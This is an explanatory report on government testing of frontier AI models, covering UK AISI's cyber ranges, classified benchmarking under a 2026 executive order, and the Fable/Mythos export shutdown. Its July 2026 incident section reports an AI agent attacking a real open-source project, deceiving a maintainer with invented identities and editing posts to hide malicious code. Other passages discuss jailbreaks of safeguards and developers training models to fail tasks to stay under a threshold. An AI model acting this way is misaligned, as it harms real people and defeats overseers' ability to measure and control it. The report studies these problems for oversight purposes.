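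These scores depend on how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the testers let a model use. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. A lower limit would have produced lower scores.

The early ranges were also easy targets in some ways. UK AISI acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The builders had also placed the weaknesses in sequence, so there was always at least one route to the goal.

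The institute also tests safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of making a model ignore its safety rules. The time its staff needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 government announcement. They still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

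### Zero Energy

By autumn 2026 the institute needed a harder range. It spent five months building one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The range simulates a fictional company with valuable commercial research, and this time the builders did not deliberately include a route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models.

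The network has separate sections for the company's offices, system administrators and researchers, each with its own accounts and permissions. Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login. The testers gave it no help beyond stating its goal, which was to take over the Windows systems in the research section by obtaining the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use much like the password itself.

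Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 runs about 3% of the time. But both Astra models clearly performed far better than Sol.

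The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models produced theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and repaired or built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

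The institute had switched off or left out several things that a real attacker would face:

- OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off.
- Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no human or AI team watched for intruders or responded to them.
- A set of Windows security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation. One of these, Credential Guard, protects login details held in memory, so its absence may have made the models' job easier.
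- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems. Old systems often make a real network easier to attack, so this omission could have made the test harder.

A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers that face the outside world. The institute describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", though the models still had no login. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but weak evidence of whether they could get in. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the comparison between the models is still valid. The institute plans to fix the network's isolation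 and test from both outside and inside it.

The builders, a specialist company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) all missed the error. The NCSC had reviewed the architecture, but a sound design does not guarantee that routers are configured correctly. Models that explore a network for hours will probably find more such mistakes in future tests, and evaluators will have to work out afterwards whether the model solved the intended problem.

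UK AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The results are a floor for the models' ability in this network, but less clearly a floor for attacks on real companies, where defenders might catch the model in its first hour. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

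The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but one did so at the first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The result was very informative, but the institute already has to rebuild a range that took five months of work, because a test that every new model passes can no longer show which one is more dangerous.

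### The July 2026 incident

The Zero Energy cyber test ran without internet access. In an earlier cyber test, in July, UK AISI had left internet access on, and a model attacked a real software project.

The institute ran seven models 122 times in all to compare an existing range with a new one. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

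They then reviewed the records. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most came from a single agent running Mythos 5.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

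The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the files opened them only on an isolated machine. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier in place.

UK AISI had opened the connection, so no model escaped from its sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws the same distinction between this case and the break-ins during Anthropic's tests with Irregular, where the models had internet access by mistake. UK AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring detected the traffic, but nobody had built a monitor to watch the test itself while it ran.

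The task also had faults. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. This resembles the impossible tasks in OpenAI's ExploitGym, and evaluators have good reason to check that a task is solvable before giving it to an agent. The mistake does not account for all of the behaviour, since the agent acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions. The institute also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction.

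The institute was not sure whether the agent knew that its targets were real. If the agent thought the GitHub project was part of the exercise, the deception is weaker evidence of its character, but a successful attack would have harmed the maintainer just as much.

UK AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests until it could run them more safely. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October the institute had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed its tests, and it was resuming most of the work. The pause covered nearly all of September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Testers need secure containment as well as good tasks, because without it they can't test a model, and developers keep releasing new ones in the meantime.

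The institute also based a new evaluation on the incident. In late September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In the United States, CAISSI drew on its experience of running secure tests when it and two security agencies wrote the ten voluntary incident practices, according to ExecutiveGov.

UK AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. A government tester that invites an outsider to examine its own failure sets a good example. But METR lists UK AISI among its supporters, so the review would not be wholly independent.

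### Whose findings count

Developers' system cards give a rough idea of which tester they listen to. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable, its two most advanced models at the time, both listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI, even though both companies are American.

This measure is limited because the developer decides what goes into the card, and CAISI may have passed on findings that were too sensitive to publish. OpenAI publicly credited CAISI in 2025 for the attack on ChatGPT Agent. Still, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that because the labs are American, it would be good for the United States to be able to do what UK AISI does.

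CAISI and its evaluations also seem to have had little influence when the Commerce Department, which it belongs to, used export controls to block Mythos and Fable in June 2026. The centre seems to have tested the model in question days before it went offline. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among people the president listens to, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The centre had a similarly small role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

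UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but other parts of the British government use its work. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the institute shared the Zero Energy findings with the prime minister before he gave a statement on keeping AI under human control, the day before publication. The NCSC then advised organisations to take old systems offline, disconnect anything that does not need the internet and treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

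That influence was clearer on defenders than on OpenAI, which had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale two weeks before the report appeared. OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, with extra checks for customers who wanted broader access for cyber work. If the British government had judged those safeguards too weak, it could not have made OpenAI delay the release.

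### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the US administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

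In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement of informal reporting to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings, even on biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan technical experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, thinks the administration is recasting model safety as a national security question that calls for secrecy and presidential discretion. In his view, this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

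Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Mythos gives this view some support, because CAISI had the technical knowledge but was left out of the discussions. Officials who already work for Kratsios and Cairncross would at least be harder to overlook.

Political pressure could also work against a company. In April the White House removed a new director of the centre after four days, a decision that Transformer attributes partly to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. An administration might want the centre's reports to be gentler or harsher depending on whether it likes the developer. Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters reports that anyone has changed a finding, but the administration has stopped the centre from publishing its assessments since June, so outsiders would struggle to tell if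 someone had.

UK AISI looks more independent because it publishes its scores along with the mistakes in its own tests, such as the faulty router and the open internet connection. It is still close to politicians, since it sits inside a ministry and one of its leaders advises the prime minister. But publishing the scores makes it harder for a minister to soften a verdict, because the minister would have to explain away results such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs.

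## How classified testing works

Classified testing can use classified information about threats, but it lacks the protection from political pressure that UK AISI gets by publishing its scores.

### From a secret to a score

The earlier example was a test program with a real flaw that an intelligence agency has kept secret. To build that test, someone has to install the software on a test machine, write the model's instructions and build a checker that recognises a successful attack. The analyst who found the flaw may never have tested a language model, and a good test writer may have no clearance, or may be cleared but have no need to know about this flaw.

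Few people can check a classified task for mistakes. Even tests with more reviewers have had many. Some tasks in OpenAI's ExploitGym were impossible, and three organisations overlooked the faulty router in Zero Energy. Classified tests probably have more such faults, and the faults probably last longer. The agency also needs a new task once the software's maker finds the secret flaw and publishes a fix, because later models can learn about the flaw in training.

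Next, the testers have to bring the model and the task together. They can install a copy of the model in the secure facility, but the developer must then hand over its most valuable property, and the facility needs enough chips to run it. The copy may also lack the misuse filters in the product on sale, since developers often run these as separate programs, and a test of the model alone would measure its ability but not the filters. Or the testers can leave the model on the developer's computers and send it the tasks, but classified text may go only to computers and staff that the government has approved to handle it, and most of a developer's are not approved.

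The National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency for codebreaking and electronic surveillance, might use either a company-hosted service or a government-controlled environment. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, an article about the agency's deputy director, lists both among the possible forms of access. Hosted access can be cut off for reasons unrelated to testing. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) reported that a dispute between the government and Anthropic had cut off some of the agency's users.

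Cleared staff then run the test, and they are likely to elicit less of what the model can do. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an objection that the engineers who best know how to get results from a model work for its developer and mostly have no clearance. The US government normally gives clearances only to citizens, which rules out the developers' foreign employees. Without skilled elicitation, a secret test could produce a figure as misleading as GPT-4 Turbo's first score on Meta's buffer overflow tests.

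The developer's engineers can partly remedy this by tuning the tools on unclassified programs with old, public flaws. Cleared testers can then run the same setup on the secret programs. This works less well the more the secret task differs from the practice tasks, and it may differ a lot if the agency is protecting an unusual method of attack.

The results go to a few officials. As with any test, a low score is weak evidence of safety, but an official who sees only a summary may not realise this, and outside experts cannot point it out because they cannot see the results. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks who gets to learn the findings of such assessments.

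Finally, the developer can't fix a problem unless it learns something about what the testers found. If the model exploited the secret flaw, the testers might tell the company only that the model is above the threshold. The company would then have to hold back the whole model or block a wide range of requests, including many from people defending their own networks. A narrower fix would require details that its engineers may not be allowed to see. The testers could also write an unclassified version of their findings that is detailed enough to be useful, as the US nuclear weapons agency did for Anthropic.

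### The nuclear agency and Anthropic

In April 2024, experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to get dangerous information out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot programme would run until February 2025 and cover the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic supplied the model through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business and believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

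The NNSA's staff did the questioning because they knew which answers would help someone build a bomb. Anthropic's account of the project gives no results from this stage. After a year, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and harmless. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate weapons work from questions about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's security classification low enough to share with Anthropic's team, which used the list to build the classifier.

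The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate test prompts, which numbered more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the classifier on the prompts, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections before they repeated the process.

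The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Missing 5.2% of the weapons prompts made only 3.8% of all labels wrong, so nearly three quarters of the prompts were about weapons. If there were about 300 prompts, roughly 80 were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, nearly everyone asking about nuclear physics is harmless, and even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms per million such conversations.

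The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system identified as harmless after summarising several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is only mildly encouraging, because the red-teamers were writing deliberately suspicious prompts, while a weapons engineer would try to sound like a student. Anthropic considers the classifier effective in real use but gives no error rates for it.

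The project still solved the problem of returning secret findings to a developer, because it gave Anthropic's uncleared engineers something they could build with while the NNSA kept its knowledge secret. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other companies could copy it. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that CAISI's agreements of May 2026 also allow for classified testing. The next step was to tie an official decision to a classified test.

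### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The third section of President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which covers frontier models, gave three departments 60 days to design "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The departments were the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the president's science adviser, the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director) and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST).

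The same departments set a secret threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The director consults the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. This list omits the Commerce Department, whose testing centre could influence the benchmark's design through NIST but has no guaranteed role in the decision. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian regulator.

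The designation depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the "other trusted partners", not before public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait longer. The order also sets no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered.

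According to Breaking Defense (2026), companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency must maintain its benchmark whether or not they cooperate. This is true of models on sale, which the NSA can test as a customer, but the order does not require developers to hand over unreleased models.

After a test, the government is to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials have almost complete discretion over what they share. A company told only that its model was covered could not force them to disclose more, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

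Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

### The framework in practice

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House decided to show the framework itself, which is unclassified, only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Microsoft, Meta,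 Nvidia and the three companies that saw the draft among the participating companies.

Leaks give a rough picture of the contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but with no clear definition of either. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Employees would have limited access, though the article does not specify whether they work for the government or the developer. If they work for the developer, the restriction could make elicitation harder. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

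At a meeting on 4 August, officials encouraged companies to send models as close to release as possible instead of early versions, according to people familiar with the talks. Testing a nearly finished model gives results that are more relevant to the product, but leaves the company less time to make changes if the results are bad. Testing this late also misses dangers that arise while the developer is training the model or using it internally.

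The framework excludes open-weight models, including those from American developers, which nobody can recall after release. A White House review before release could do little about Chinese open-weight models anyway. Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't care about.

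Secrecy may also reduce participation. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports industry concern that companies outside the meetings won't volunteer for a review they know so little about.

In late August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". According to ExecutiveGov, he did not name any company, confirm that the NSA had received an unreleased model or say whether the arrangement was running. The NSA also wants the best models for its own intelligence work, so his remark was only partly about testing. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

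### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest example of what the government can do about a model predates the framework and involves export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to share them with foreigners within the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either version. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details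 of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationalities, so it turned both versions off for everyone. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tried the same tasks on weaker models, many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and all of them, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

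Anthropic had an incentive to play down the report, but it was right to compare the new model with older ones. If an attacker can get the same help from an older model, removing the new one makes hardly anyone safer. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The argument does not settle whether the same method could have unlocked more dangerous abilities, which officials may also have feared.

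Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reports. If he was right, government testing drove the decision. Most of the public evidence suggests otherwise:

- The classified benchmark was not due for another seven weeks, so no model could have crossed its threshold.
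- Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak.
- CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.
- In the first hours, Anthropic received only verbal evidence from the government, about a narrow method of bypassing the safeguards.
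- Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by other departments, and said that it did not need one.

The Atlantic Council quotes another explanation, which an anonymous White House official gave Politico. The official said the controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. This suggests that the company's response mattered at least as much as what its model could do. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision entirely arbitrary and notes that the government's quarrel with Anthropic makes the motive hard to judge. The Pentagon had named the company a supply chain risk in March. CAISI could have given ministers a secret assessment harsher than what it told Anthropic, but Kessler's brief answer is weak evidence that it did.

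Testing seems to have mattered more in ending the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests, and CAISI tested it. On 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time. When he withdrew the controls four days later, he cited BIS's evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches an unintended user, such as a foreign military. But Anthropic had also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, so the reopening resulted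 from negotiation as well as testing.

The order's legal basis was shaky. The department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using the model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

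### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after Anthropic's case, two White House offices, run by the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company for such a limit before a release.

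On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making them the long-term default. In early July, the administration approved a broad launch.

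OpenAI's own tests had put GPT-5.6's cyber ability below "Critical". The government would support a wider launch only if no concerns emerged in the extra weeks, so a bad test result could have delayed it further. But government offices imposed the restriction before that testing, while they were still working out how to evaluate models, and no published result shows why access was safe for 20 customers but not for 200.

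### Is it licensing?

Commentators who seldom agree have called the arrangement a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used nearly the same words to Semafor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the events of June proved correct an earlier prediction that the voluntary programme would become compulsory approval in practice.

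A licence is permission required before acting. Anthropic released Fable 5 without such permission and the government acted three days later, so that case is closer to a product recall. GPT-5.6 is closer to a licensing case, because OpenAI held back a finished product until officials agreed. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its restrictions voluntary, but the company had just watched its main competitor lose its best models for two weeks. Kessler made the connection explicit in July when he was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

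The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, views the order more favourably, as standardising what companies already did, such as OpenAI's programme to give trusted cyber defenders early access. This fairly describes section 3 on paper, but OpenAI's programme did not require officials to approve every customer.

Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit that had no law behind it, and the order invokes no such law. But a developer would have to be willing to sue to get that protection. Anthropic said publicly that the shutdown was a mistake, but complied the same evening. Developers also need the government as a customer, so an informal request can work almost as well as a legal power.

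The licensing claim therefore holds in practice for a few large American developers of closed models, at least for June and July 2026, but not for open-weight models or Chinese companies. Even those American developers did not get what a licensing system usually provides, such as known criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Developers of frontier models also cannot work out their obligations from published thresholds. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that companies have long been able to do this under export rules for encryption and computer hardware, even though the government kept its methods of assessment secret.

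The classified benchmark could eventually make these decisions less arbitrary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls it scaffolding for a mandatory system, because such a system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. But there is little sign yet that the benchmark is used to decide anything. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause the work. The administration was responding to the companies' own disclosures, and its request concerned research rather than the release of a model.

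VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, the case for calling this licensing is stronger than it was in June, because officials would be stopping models before anyone could buy them. However, he doesn't name the models or his sources for this. Whatever review GPT-6 Astra went through, OpenAI was able to release it in September with a cyber rating of "Critical", a level GPT-5.6 had not reached when the government limited it to 20 companies.

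## What needs to be secret in a test

Five things about a test can be secret: its tasks, its method, its threshold, its results, and the fact that a particular model has taken it. The government classified the benchmark and threshold under Executive Order 14409, and officials have not disclosed most of the rest. But a good reason for hiding one of these often doesn't justify hiding another. For instance, attackers could use a secret flaw in hospital software, but not the number of tasks in the test.

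The administration has given only general reasons for secrecy. DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) quotes the order's premise that advanced models "introduce new national security considerations", which explains why the NSA takes part but not what it needs to keep secret. In September, after a nonprofit sued over the framework, the White House argued that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A spokesperson added that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone.

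### The tasks

Secrecy keeps test tasks out of training data and working attacks away from criminals. A private test set does both without classification, as long as the evaluator guards it well. Classification matters when the tasks would reveal what an agency knows. If thirty tasks attacked one company's routers and none attacked its rival's, a foreign spy service could guess which routers the NSA knew how to break into. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, opposes most of the order's secrecy, but she writes in Tech Policy Press that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

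Keeping the tasks secret means that few people can find mistakes in them, but the secrecy need not be permanent. Once a software maker has found and fixed a secret flaw, the agency could release the task built on it. Outsiders could then check whether the task was solvable and whether the scoring worked, which would give them some idea of how good the remaining tasks are. The agency might resist, because the release would show that it had known about the flaw and not told the maker.

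Even critics of the order tend to accept secret tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is comfortable with keeping test contents confidential because this prevents contamination and gaming. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation points out that developers routinely publish results on biological and cyber risks without publishing the questions. For example, readers learned, without seeing the questions, that GPT-6 Astra far outscored human virologists on SecureBio's virology test.

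Hammond proposes that the NSA build a confidential benchmark, which he calls NSAbench, and a portal where anyone could submit a model to be tested on it. This would keep the tasks secret while letting a small company or a university get a score as easily as OpenAI. However, the scores would reveal some information about the tasks. Someone could submit a model that solves 60 of 100 tasks, then submit a copy rigged to fail whenever a task involves a certain browser. If the copy solved 48, about a dozen of the tasks probably involved that browser. With enough rigged copies, a spy could work out what much of the benchmark contains.

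The NSA could limit this by checking who submits models, capping the number of attempts and reporting only whether a model is above the threshold. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, compared with up to 6.7 bits for a whole-number score from 0 to 100, but it is also much less useful to an honest developer. The proposal is still good, though it would probably work better with registered users than with "anyone".

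### The method

A test's method includes the instructions and tools that testers give the model, the number of attempts, the limit on tokens and the scoring rules. Testers have good reason to hide some of this, because good elicitation tools also help attackers, and publishing the NSA's tools might reveal how its hackers work. But people who know nothing about the method can learn little from a score.

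Suppose a model solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 independent tasks. The standard error, which measures how much such a score typically varies by chance, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 50% to 70%. If the threshold is 65, the model scores below it, but its true success rate could easily be on either side. A model with a true rate of 60% would score 65 or more about 18% of the time, and a better model with a true rate of 70% would score below 65 about 12% of the time. With one run each, the NSA could restrict the weaker model and clear the stronger one by chance.

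Adding tasks reduces the standard error only slowly. Bringing it down to one point would take 2,400 tasks, and secret flaws are scarce. The tasks may also not be independent. If the 100 tasks were five variations on each of 20 flaws, and a model that could exploit a flaw always solved all five, the benchmark would provide only 20 independent results. The standard error would then be about 11 points and the interval would run from below 40% to above 80%, but the summary given to officials would still report a score of 60 out of 100.

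An outside statistician could catch this problem by knowing the number of tasks, which of them share a flaw, and how the model did on each run. These facts would not identify the software or the flaws, and they are among the things Mowshowitz wants to be public. He thinks hiding a benchmark's overall structure and results is much more dangerous than hiding its contents, and gains little. The statistical problem supports his argument about structure. Deciding what to disclose about the tools is harder, because a full description could help an attacker, but the testers could at least disclose how much time and computing power they used.

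There may not be much method to hide. Reed Albergotti of Semafor thinks the public shouldn't conclude that the government is hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet", though he grants that secrecy does not inspire confidence and that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. He compares AI safety with aviation in the 1920s, when the science and regulation that would make flying safe were still decades away. In his view, the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, for both attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

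When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, the main drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, made the less charitable guess that officials were classifying the process to hide that they couldn't agree on anything better than a limit of 10^26 operations on training computation. Neither man had seen the benchmark, which didn't exist yet when Ball wrote. If either is right, secrecy mainly spares officials embarrassment. Albergotti's comparison is also a reason not to keep an immature method secret, since flying became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes.

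### The threshold

A developer that knows the threshold can aim just below it, for example by training a model to fail a few tasks that it could solve. Foreign governments might also learn from a published threshold how much AI-assisted hacking the United States thinks it can withstand. Both reasons for keeping the threshold secret are weaker if the tasks stay secret. A developer that cannot run the tasks does not know whether its model would score 55 or 75, so it gains little from learning that the threshold is 65.

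Ball objected that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so the researchers training a model would not know whether the order covered it. He is right that this is a strange position, and the order only partly remedies it by letting a company ask about a model under development. But publishing only the number would not help these researchers much, because they can't run the tasks. They would need a description of the abilities that count, a public practice test that roughly tracks the secret one, or something like Hammond's portal.

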